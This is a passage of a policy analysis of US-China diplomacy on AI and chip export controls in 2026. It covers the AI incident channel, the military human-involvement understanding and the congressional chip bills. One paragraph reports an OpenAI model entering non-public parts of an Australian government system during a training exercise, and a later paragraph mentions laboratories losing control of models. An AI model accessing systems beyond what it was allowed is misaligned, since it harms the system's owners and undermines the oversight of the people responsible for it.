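The boards still differ from Trump's usual dealings with Xi because they give officials a reason to keep meeting between summits. Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, thought regular negotiation might stop either side from arbitrarily breaking the truce, even if it did not increase trust between them. The leaders did not extend the truce in Beijing, which Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society Policy Institute, considered a sign of serious disagreement within both governments. Trump and Xi endorsed an extension in September.

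### Washington: the AI incident channel

Bessent, the chief economic negotiator, also took charge of the American side of the AI talks. David Sacks, who had led White House AI policy, had moved to an advisory role in March. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that Bessent would lead the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI.

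The two teams discussed AI that month during their trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent focused on creating a channel for AI incidents. Combining the subjects is practical because the negotiators know each other and meet anyway, but a breakdown in the trade talks would probably interrupt the AI talks.

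Xi paid a state visit to the United States from September 23 to 25, and this time both governments addressed AI in writing. The American account is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Yonhap quoted its lines on AI. The Chinese account is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

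| Subject | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

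Such similar wording suggests that negotiators had agreed on a common text, which they had not done for many of the Busan terms. The dialogue and the channel are therefore the year's best documented AI commitments.

They are also very short, and the AI item on the Chinese list is less precise than the next one, which concerns two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Bessent had said only that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models.

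An incident from June 2026 shows why a definition would help. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that individual records were involved. It would be natural to call this an AI incident, because an American model got into a foreign government's system, but it did not involve China. The published wording does not settle whether Washington would owe Beijing a warning about such a case. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's system, Chinese officials might have taken it for an American cyber attack, and an early warning could have been very valuable.

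Christopher LaRoche made a similar argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to EconoTimes. He argued that Washington and Moscow kept up crisis contacts during the Cold War, but Washington and Beijing have no shared criteria for when to notify each other of an AI incident and no common understanding of how to respond. Either government could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack.

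Even with good criteria, the government receiving a warning would have to believe it. A government that had carried out a deliberate cyber attack could use the channel to call it an accident. After an accident, officials might keep quiet to avoid revealing what a model can do, or that a laboratory had lost control of it. Officials can only pass on what their companies tell them, so the channel also depends on how well each country's laboratories report incidents to their own government. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, and warned that distrust could hinder even those.

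According to the Chinese list, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". If a military AI system malfunctioned, officials would have to decide which of the two channels to use. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but analysts considered the new working groups important because they could keep disputes from escalating.

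### Whether China agreed to say "super intelligence"

The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound "fake".

China's list uses "AI" throughout. On September 26 a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the American wording. A spokesperson replied that China took the American position seriously and respected the American choice of term, according to 羊城派's transcript, *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). The spokesperson did not say that China would adopt the term, and kept using the ordinary Chinese one for artificial intelligence. The spokesperson was politely declining the American term, or at least not confirming what the White House had announced.

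The difference matters mainly if it affects what the channel covers. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms humans at nearly everything, and in that sense an "SI incident" could involve only the most advanced models. The administration uses the term for all AI, which would make the American and Chinese texts equivalent. The published sentences define neither term.

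Beijing and Washington also disagree about what the dialogue is for. In May, Bessent said the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI and "roll those out to the world". On September 28, a foreign reporter suggested to Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun that the new arrangement looked closer to the American preference for narrow safety alerts than to China's preference for broad multilateral rules. Guo did not address the comparison, but said that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was willing to keep talking to Washington through the dialogue, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

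### Shenzhen: humans in military decisions

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the Shenzhen meeting to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the dialogue had not listed either subject.

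The meeting on November 19 lasted about an hour. Trump told Xi that "we are never going to have a problem" as long as the two of them were in charge. Xi spoke of managing differences and building on recent progress.

Bessent announced the main result for AI the next day, in a CNBC interview after returning from China. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in three ways: humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

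These are three different rules. Some warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly. The first rule would seem to forbid these guns, while the other two would probably allow them. If a commander launches a swarm of drones that then choose their own targets, the operation satisfies the third rule because a human launched it, but it could well violate the second.

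"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which Biden and Xi used in 2024. An officer who takes a few seconds to approve a list of targets from an AI system is involved in the decision but may control very little of it. But the Shenzhen understanding covers far more than nuclear weapons. Both militaries have strong reasons to automate conventional warfare, so a promise to keep humans in those decisions would require them to give something up, especially in its first version. Each would also find it hard to check that the other was keeping the promise, since the same drone can fly with or without a human approving its targets.

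The Reuters report quotes neither an agreed text nor a Chinese official. It mentions "other safeguards" in the agreement without naming them. The two governments had disagreed about the Busan terms even though accounts of those terms had been published. Bessent described the military rule in three ways in one interview, which leaves much more room for disagreement.

When asked about the Nvidia scandal, Bessent also said the spying allegations around Jensen Huang had not come up in the meeting between Trump and Xi. He did not say whether officials had raised them elsewhere in Shenzhen.

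He clarified that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, having said a week earlier that Trump did not want China to receive any Nvidia chips above the H100. He attributed the low sales to a "paucity of orders" from China, although Beijing's import limits had held back companies that wanted the chips.

### How firm each commitment is

The table gives the position as of November 21, 2026.

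| Item | Written down | Specific | Verifiable | In operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Yes, by both governments | Gives a broad topic and a month | Meetings are, their contents are not | Talks in September; no separate date for a November session as of November 17 |
| AI incident channel | Yes, by both governments | No threshold, deadline or named office | A withheld warning would be hard to detect | Bessent still spoke of establishing it on November 10 |
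| "Super intelligence" wording | By the White House; China "respects" the term | Yes | Yes, from official documents | In American documents |
| Military crisis memorandum | Plan announced, text still to come | Not specific to AI | Depends on the text | Not concluded as of September 26 |
| Exchange on testing models | In Bessent's speech | Names a subject | Hard to check | Expected as of November 10 |
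| Humans in military decisions | In Bessent's interview | Three versions | Hardly at all | Unknown |
| Board of Trade | Yes, by both governments | $30 billion of goods each way | Yes, from tariff schedules | First meeting November 13; tariff cuts not final |
| Board of Investment | By the White House | A forum with no stated targets | Meetings are | Since September, according to the White House |

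The trade commitments are much easier to check than the AI ones, partly because tariff rates are published. But negotiators could have made the incident channel less vague without revealing anything secret, by naming an office on each side, setting a deadline for giving notice and listing a few kinds of incident. They may have run out of time before the September summit or found that they disagreed.

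### No restriction on developing AI

Nothing on this list restricts AI development, so a laboratory in either country could train a model of any size without breaking these commitments. The only item that would count as a limit on AI is the understanding on military decisions, which concerns how armed forces use the technology. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

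Exchanging methods for testing models might eventually help the two governments limit dangerous ones, because they would first need to agree on how to recognise them. But as Bessent described it, the exchange would not oblige anyone to delay a release after a bad result. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) described the dialogue as carrying no commitment to slow AI development.

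Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In the interview where he announced the military understanding, Bessent said American laboratories needed to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. The administration had also tightened its chip controls three days before the leaders met.

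MacCarthy and Schonander supported the talks but did not want them to go much further. They argued for a modest exchange on shared technical risks such as cyber attacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems. They wanted to exclude export controls and policy on open models, and they opposed anything resembling an arms control negotiation. Their approach gives the two sides less to disagree about, but it also rules out the bargain in which China accepts a cap in return for chips.

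Tsinghua CISS, a think tank at a Beijing university, was more hopeful. In September it published an article that found the two countries beginning to converge on the importance of AI safety. The article cited Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who had called for "urgent action". His call is evidence of concern among people who build AI, but the two governments had not turned such concerns into a joint commitment on AI development.

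### Preparations for Miami

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In his November 10 speech, Bessent called the frequency of the meetings historic and said the presidents' relationship now defined relations between their countries, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

Trade was the most urgent issue. American officials had said before the Shenzhen meeting that it would not produce agreements on the Board of Trade, and Reuters reported on November 21 that decisions on the final tariff cuts and the future of the truce appeared to be left for the Miami summit. The truce expires on January 10, 2027, less than a month after that summit. The Board of Trade's agricultural working group was due to meet for the first time soon. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington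 consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chip controls, and that the two sides might start there to build trust.

Both governments had promised to hold another exchange on the risks and benefits of AI in or by November, but by November 17 neither had announced a date for it separate from the leaders' meeting. Yonhap had interpreted the promise as referring to the Shenzhen meeting itself. If that is right, the leaders had one hour to cover AI along with trade, farm purchases and Iran.

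## How Congress responded, July 2025 to December 2026

While both governments prepared for the Miami summit, Congress came close to writing some of the chip controls into law. By December 4, 2026, House and Senate leaders had agreed to add three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Neither chamber had voted on the combined text. The effort had begun in July 2025 with letters of protest about the H20.

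### From letters to the GAIN AI Act

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on July 18, 2025, four days after Nvidia announced that H20 licences were coming. He objected that the chip was far better than anything Chinese companies could make and would speed up China's work on AI. In September, House members also objected to the 15 percent payment on legal grounds. Lutnick could ignore these letters because Congress had no power to block a licence.

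Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, introduced the GAIN AI Act that August. A company seeking a licence to sell advanced chips to China would have had to certify that it had offered them to American buyers first. The bill's premise was that demand for such chips "far exceeds the supply" and that American firms were waiting "many months, if not longer", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025). Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, included the language in his proposed additions to the fiscal 2026 defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so members often attach measures to it that would not get their own floor vote.

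Banks's bill avoided the argument over how dangerous the chips were, because a senator who thought the H20 harmless could still vote to give American buyers priority. The bill also split the industry. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy huge numbers of Nvidia's chips, supported it, while Nvidia opposed it and said its foreign sales did not deprive American customers of anything.

On October 9, 2025, the Senate passed its defence bill, which included Banks's GAIN AI measure. The vote was 77 to 20, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *ICYMI*, but senators were voting on the whole bill, so the margin is weak evidence of support for GAIN AI itself.

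Each chamber normally passes its own version of the NDAA, and negotiators then settle on a single text for both to approve. The House version had no equivalent of GAIN AI, so the negotiators could drop the measure without anyone having to vote against it. Faisal recalls that Nvidia lobbied for that outcome with White House backing. The final text, released on December 7, left GAIN AI out. Trump announced the H200 sales the next day.

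Banks got part of what he wanted in the January 2026 rule on the H200, which required exporters to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) traces that idea to GAIN AI. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can withdraw the rule as quickly as it issued it.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on December 18, 2025, ten days after Trump's H200 announcement. All six original cosponsors were Republicans, according to *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a summary by FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill. In the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025), Mast said he wanted Congress to oversee chip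 sales "just as it does with arms sales".

Under the arms sales procedure, the administration notifies Congress of a large sale and waits, usually for 30 days. During that time, Congress can pass a joint resolution to block the sale, but the president can veto it, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. The waiting period still gives members time to embarrass an administration or bargain with it, and officials have to put their reasons in writing.

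David Sacks, who led White House AI policy at the time, opposed Mast's bill. The committee approved it anyway on January 21, 2026, by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present (Roll Call, 2026). Democrats backed the bill after the committee added a two-year ban on selling advanced chips to China and other adversaries, according to *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, 2026).

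Banks introduced a Senate version on April 30 with two other Republicans, Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts, and three Democrats, Elizabeth Warren, Jeanne Shaheen and Catherine Cortez Masto. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) sorts data-centre chips into two tiers. "Covered" chips would need a licence for China, and BIS could not replace individual licences with a blanket approval. BIS would have to refuse every application for a "restricted" chip. The scores from the export rules place the main chips as follows:

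| Chip | Total processing performance (TPP) | Tier in the April bill | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | Covered | Memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes a second, against a limit of 1,400 |
| H200 | 15,832 | Covered | TPP above 4,800 but below 21,000 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | Restricted | TPP above 21,000 |
| Any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 | 4,800 or more | Restricted | Lower limit for new chips |

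The limit on memory bandwidth would close, by statute, the gap that had allowed exports of the H20. The limit in the last row would stop Nvidia from designing another chip for China just below the main limit. The ban would apply to new models starting at less than a quarter of the TPP that the bill allows for older ones.

A chip with a performance density of 21 or more could also fall into the restricted tier, even if its TPP was well under 21,000. The H200's silicon measures about 814 square millimetres, giving it a density of about 19.4, so it stays just inside the covered tier on that test too.

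BIS would have to send Congress the application and proposed licence for a covered chip at least 30 days before approving it, or 60 days if it sent them between July 10 and September 7, when members are often away. The submission would identify the buyer and the number of chips. BIS would also have to certify that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, directly or indirectly. That would be hard to certify for a company on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, such as Tencent.

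BIS would also have to certify that the sale would not harm the American advantage over China in total installed computing power. This looks even harder, because any chip sold to China without an extra one going to an American data centre reduces that advantage a little. Read literally, the condition would rule out almost every sale. Officials would presumably read it as allowing small reductions, but the bill sets no limit. Supporters think the advantage is large, and FDD Action (2026) quoted a Chinese estimate that American computing resources may be "one to two orders of magnitude larger than ours", or 10 to 100 times as large.

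The April bill would also have cancelled every existing licence for covered chips in China, including those for the H200. BIS would then have had to refuse all new applications until two weeks after the Commerce Department gave Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The bill set no deadline for that strategy, so the department could have prolonged or shortened the freeze by choosing when to submit it.

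In July, Banks announced that the bill would go into the defence bill, and his office described a milder version of it. The ban on the most advanced chips would last 18 months. For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would certify that exports did not undermine American supply, divert factory capacity, break existing controls on users or give unauthorised parties remote access. These conditions closely follow the January rule. The announcement did not mention cancelling existing licences or freezing new ones. Under this version, BIS could keep licensing the H200 but would have to justify each licence to Congress first.

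### Tracking chips and controlling the machines that make them

Besides buying American exports, Chinese companies get chips from smugglers and domestic factories. Two other bills deal with those two sources.

Cotton's Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location of advanced chips. Exporters would have to notify the government if someone diverted a chip from its intended location or tampered with it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, proposed a version for the House defence bill. Under the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the Commerce Department would first assess which mechanisms could reliably verify a chip's location.

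One candidate uses the speed of light. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns a reply that only it could have signed. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Kuala Lumpur cannot be in Shenzhen. A slow reply proves less, because ordinary network delays could cause it. The method also doesn't show who is using the chip, so a chip in Malaysia used by a company in Shanghai would pass.

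The MATCH Act would have the Commerce and State departments press allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. Ricketts introduced it with Republican Jim Risch and Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader. The bill mainly targets ASML of the Netherlands, whose machines print circuit patterns onto silicon, and Tokyo Electron of Japan. If allies did not align their controls with U.S. rules within 150 days, Washington would impose its own licensing requirements on their companies' equipment.

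A chip factory needs spare parts and visiting engineers to keep these machines running, so a ban on servicing could hurt China sooner than a ban on new sales. An earlier draft of the bill would have barred ASML from servicing restricted tools in China, but during the negotiations lawmakers softened this to a requirement that it get American permission. The Dutch government objected to the bill on ASML's behalf.

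### The bill on remote access

The Remote Access Security Act, sponsored by New York Republican Mike Lawler, would let the Commerce Department control remote access to advanced chips. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. BIS had long held that renting out computing power was not an export.

The November 2026 rule addressed the same problem differently, by requiring licences for the chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies. BIS could do that under its existing powers, but a court may reject its claim to authority over chips that had already left the country. The government's legal position would be much stronger if Congress listed remote access among the things the department may control. According to Faisal, negotiators had added language on remote access to the AI OVERWATCH Act by December, with the support of Republican senator Dave McCormick.

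The table gives the position of the four bills as of December 4, 2026:

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Earlier vote | Place in the defence bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Mast; Banks and Warren | House committee, 42–2 | Leaders agreed to attach it |
| Chip Security Act | Huizenga; Cotton | House committee, 42–0 | Leaders agreed to attach it |
| MATCH Act | Ricketts and Schumer | House committee approved a version | Leaders agreed to attach it |
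| Remote Access Security Act | Lawler | House, 369–22 | Related language in the AI OVERWATCH Act |

### The fiscal 2027 defence bill stalls

In mid-July 2026, Wicker agreed to put the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts in the manager's amendment, a package of changes that the managers of the Senate's defence bill offer together. As part of the move, the AI OVERWATCH ban on Blackwell sales was shortened from two years to 18 months, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. The administration had not taken a public position on the bills.

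Banks announced that he had "secured" his bill's inclusion in the Senate NDAA, but the Senate could not adopt it as an amendment until it took up the defence bill. A motion to start debate on July 14 got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. Democrats voted against it because of the Iran war and the defence bill's cost.

The House passed its own version on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). An earlier attempt to bring it to the floor had failed, and Republican leaders had arranged to attach an unrelated bill on voter eligibility. MeriTalk counted only six Democrats in favour and seven Republicans against. Those close, partisan votes reflected disagreements over war, money and elections, but the committee votes in the table suggest that the parties were much closer on chips.

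Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing objected within days of the news about the three bills.

The Senate bill did not advance until after the November elections. When Xi came to Washington in September, Senate Democrats used the visit to demand votes on the chip bills. "Trump is handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race," Schumer said. A White House spokesman answered that Democrats had stood by while the Biden administration let critical technology go abroad. Nvidia did sell chips to China under Biden, but those chips fell below the published thresholds, which the H200 far exceeds.

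### What the opponents argued

On September 3, the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led a letter from industry groups asking congressional leaders to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill. The groups argued that the act would reinforce "the perception that U.S. products and services cannot be trusted". Beijing's suspicion that the H20 contained back doors was some evidence for this, and buyers in India or the Gulf might have the same worry. Among the large AI companies, Anthropic stayed out of the campaign against the bills, according to Axios reporting cited by Roll Call.

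Nvidia and AMD also asked the White House, which had helped GAIN AI's opponents the year before, to get the chip provisions removed or weakened, Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, publicly argued the industry's case in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), urging members to protect American technology without harming the companies that make AI chips.

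The companies' most direct complaint was about lost sales. Nvidia made $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China in its latest quarter, but it has stopped those shipments and told investors to expect no revenue from the country. The bill would have little effect on Nvidia's sales in the short term, because it would leave the H200 eligible for licences and the administration already refuses to license Blackwell. But Nvidia would lose the chance to sell Blackwell in China if Trump changed his mind. ASML has more at risk, because it expects about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China.

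Opponents also said that a ban would push Chinese companies towards Huawei. Supporters of exports argued in January that the permitted chips were not the most advanced and kept Beijing dependent on American technology, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group lobbying for the bill, replied in a fact sheet it gave to Republicans on the House committee that China had admitted it could not beat the United States in AI without better chips.

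Events since then have weakened the case for dependence. Beijing held back imports of the H200 while Washington was licensing it, so Chinese companies were already turning to domestic chips without an American ban. If the MATCH Act keeps Huawei's suppliers from buying or maintaining the machines they need, a ban on American chips would give Huawei more customers than it could supply. But the machines already in China will keep running for a while, and the bill could drive Chinese toolmakers to improve faster.

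The White House had its own reason to resist the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would limit Trump's freedom to offer, withhold and reprice chips. It would stop him from offering Blackwell chips for 18 months and delay every other licence by at least 30 days. Warren thought the purpose of legislating was to limit that freedom. She said in September that Congress should set the policy, and that Jensen Huang "should be nowhere near the negotiating table" during Xi's visit.

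### The Nvidia scandal and the licence records

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published its figures on licensed chips on November 19, as the scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed unfolded. The Export Control Reform Act bars a committee that obtains confidential licence files from disclosing them unless the full committee determines that withholding them would be contrary to the national interest, so Mast could not lawfully have released such files on his own.

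In January, when his bill was before the committee, Mast had warned that companies like Nvidia wanted to sell "millions" of chips to Chinese military companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). The records largely supported his claim about scale, since exporters had applied to send 3.4 million chips to Chinese buyers of all kinds and BIS had licensed 225,000 for those two companies. The public learned these totals six months after BIS issued the last of those licenses, whereas the AI OVERWATCH Act would have given Congress the applications before BIS approved them.

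Derek Scissors and Audrye Wong of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026) that Washington could not claim to want to win the AI race while "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit".

The scandal explains only part of the bills' progress. The Chip Security Act had passed its House committee unanimously in March, and all three bills had been in the Senate package since July. Two important holdouts did change their positions in the weeks after the scandal broke. They were Nvidia and Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. Scott's consent mattered because his committee is responsible for export controls.

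Nvidia acted first, announcing on November 30 that cloud companies renting out its chips outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Almost three months earlier, an industry group that includes Nvidia had warned that even the impression of government control over American technology was harmful.

On December 3, Scott signalled support for the bills for the first time, according to Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal described him as the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed. Shortly afterwards, Scott opened a nationally televised hearing with Huang as the witness. Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting Nvidia's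 AI chips.

Banks returned to the GAIN AI Act. He told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment Banks attributed to him. The exchange suggests that Nvidia had stopped openly opposing the bill, at least on camera.

Paktechstan reported on December 4 that senators had voted to subpoena Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he skips a December 17 hearing on Nvidia chips in China.

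### Where the bills stood in early December

As of December 4, the final text of the defence bill was still unpublished, but Bloomberg expected it within days. Until it is released, nobody outside the negotiations can be sure whether the April bill's cancellation of existing H200 licences has really been dropped, or whether Congress would get a special procedure for blocking licences during the 30-day window.

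Trump does not appear to have endorsed the three bills. Banks says his bill "codifies" the president's restrictions, which is a fair description of the ban on Blackwell but less so of the congressional review, which would limit a power Trump has used freely. Trump could veto the whole defence bill over the review. He vetoed the fiscal 2021 defence bill for other reasons, but Congress overrode him.

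Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill before it goes to the president. Democrats won the midterm elections in November, but the new Congress does not sit until January, so the current one will decide. If negotiators drop the chip bills, as they dropped GAIN AI, or if the defence bill fails, the chip bills will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, a week before the trade truce expires.

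## The case that leader-to-leader deals open a way to AI limits

The bills before Congress would reduce Trump's freedom to bargain over chip controls. Some people who want limits on AI see that freedom as an opportunity, because a president willing to bargain over security controls might also bargain over AI.

Two weeks after the H20 ban, Brundage and Werner argued in *America First Meets Safety First* (2025) that Trump's focus on deals between two governments could lead to cooperation on risks that both countries face. In their view, an administration less interested in a liberal international order would quarrel less with Beijing over values, leaving room for narrow agreements based on shared interests. Jason Hausenloy, an independent AI safety researcher, proposed a much larger deal in RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025). He urged Trump to agree with China that nobody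 would build superintelligence, while the two countries went on competing in ordinary AI.

Some prominent Chinese scholars also see an opportunity. Wu (2025), in *The Case for a Grand Bargain Between America and China*, called the second Trump administration "uniquely well positioned" to reset relations because Trump does not view China in ideological terms. Li Cheng, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told China Newsweek (2026) that Trump prides himself on big deals, that his improvisation on AI could occasionally turn out well, and that China "should seize this opportunity."

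Their combined argument has four parts. First, only the leaders can overrule the officials in each country whose job is to guard against the other. Second, Trump and Xi meet often enough to keep working on a difficult subject. Third, Trump is willing to trade away export controls that earlier presidents refused to discuss. Fourth, AI is already on the summit agenda, so the two sides only have to agree on terms.

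### Overruling the security agencies

Trump went against the advice of many security specialists when he allowed sales of the H20 and then the H200. Li expected him to be less influenced by hawks in his second term. But officials can still talk a president out of a plan or delay acting on his decisions. In October 2025 Trump dropped the idea of selling Blackwell chips after Marco Rubio and almost all his other top advisers opposed it. Commerce officials also reportedly resisted action on chip diversion that he had approved three times.

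Xi faces no hostile legislature, but his officials also disagree with each other. In the DigiChina forum, Lizzi Lee described a contest between "security hawks" and "development boosters" over whether to accept the H200. Paul Triolo wrote there that a stronger détente would depend on both presidents restraining hardliners at home, which supports the view that the leaders are indispensable.

A limit on AI would require more work from officials than a chip licence does. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can license a shipment with a single decision. Commanders would have to follow different procedures for years to keep a promise about military AI, while intelligence agencies monitored whether the other side was doing the same. Trump and Xi could start that process, but they would need willing officials to carry it out.

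Trump may find it easier than a Democratic president would to win Republican support for a deal. In comments to Semafor, Republican senator James Lankford supported AI talks with China, while Democrat Richard Blumenthal doubted that Beijing could be trusted. Two senators are weak evidence, though. The America First Policy Institute's *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support* cited a poll in which 77 percent of respondents backed a deal with China, but the question described the deal as stopping terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, which few people would oppose.

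### How AI reached the agenda

The 2024 Geneva talks never had a second round, whereas Trump and Xi discussed AI at all three of their meetings in 2026. Li valued such meetings mainly because they prevent a "vertical free fall" in relations and keep other channels open. In interviews translated by Jia (2026) in *Wu Xinbo on Trumps's China visit*, Wu said lasting stability would also require working mechanisms to carry out what the leaders agreed.

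However, Biden and Xi had also put AI on their agenda, and they agreed on human control of nuclear weapons without making chip sales part of the deal. In 2026, fear of Anthropic's Mythos model gave both governments a new reason to talk. Any two leaders who were still meeting might well have put AI on the agenda.

Sceptics doubt Beijing's motives for the talks. McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China sees AI dialogues as a way to get American technology. He recalled that the Americans sent technical experts to Geneva, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, described the same mismatch but thought Chinese attitudes had since changed. Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests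 for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the results similar to his company's.

McGuire also predicted that nuclear weapons were probably the only military capability in which the two countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions goes further than he expected, if it holds. But Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it will work, so McGuire's prediction may still prove right.

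At the September summit, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). This is a problem for the argument, which relies on Trump's deal-making, because he was the more reluctant of the two in public. Xi's position was also easier to take, because China is behind and a cap on the most advanced models would restrict American laboratories first. Just before the summit, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but one on the most dangerous risks might be possible.

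Observers also disagree about how far relations have improved. Da (2026) wrote in *The Emerging U.S.-China Détente* that the leaders had reached the first consensus in more than a decade on how to define the relationship. Semafor's *Prominent Chinese scholar signals optimism over Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reported a suggestion by a former head of China analysis at the CIA that Beijing had probably approved Da's essay. If so, the essay is a good guide to official thinking but not an independent assessment. Hass (2026) found in *Why Beijing isn’t taking the bait with Trump* that Trump's conciliatory gestures had not made China less wary.

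### What Washington got for each concession

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that strong controls on AI chips "should not be up for negotiation", according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). Singer recalls that in 2024 the United States rejected any exchange of chips for safety commitments. Trump has abandoned Sullivan's principle. The table lists what he received in return, based on public evidence up to December 5, 2026.

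| American concession | What Washington got | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement to lift the restrictions it had imposed in the rare-earth dispute, June 2025 | Chinese approval of rare-earth exports | Documented: the London framework paired them |
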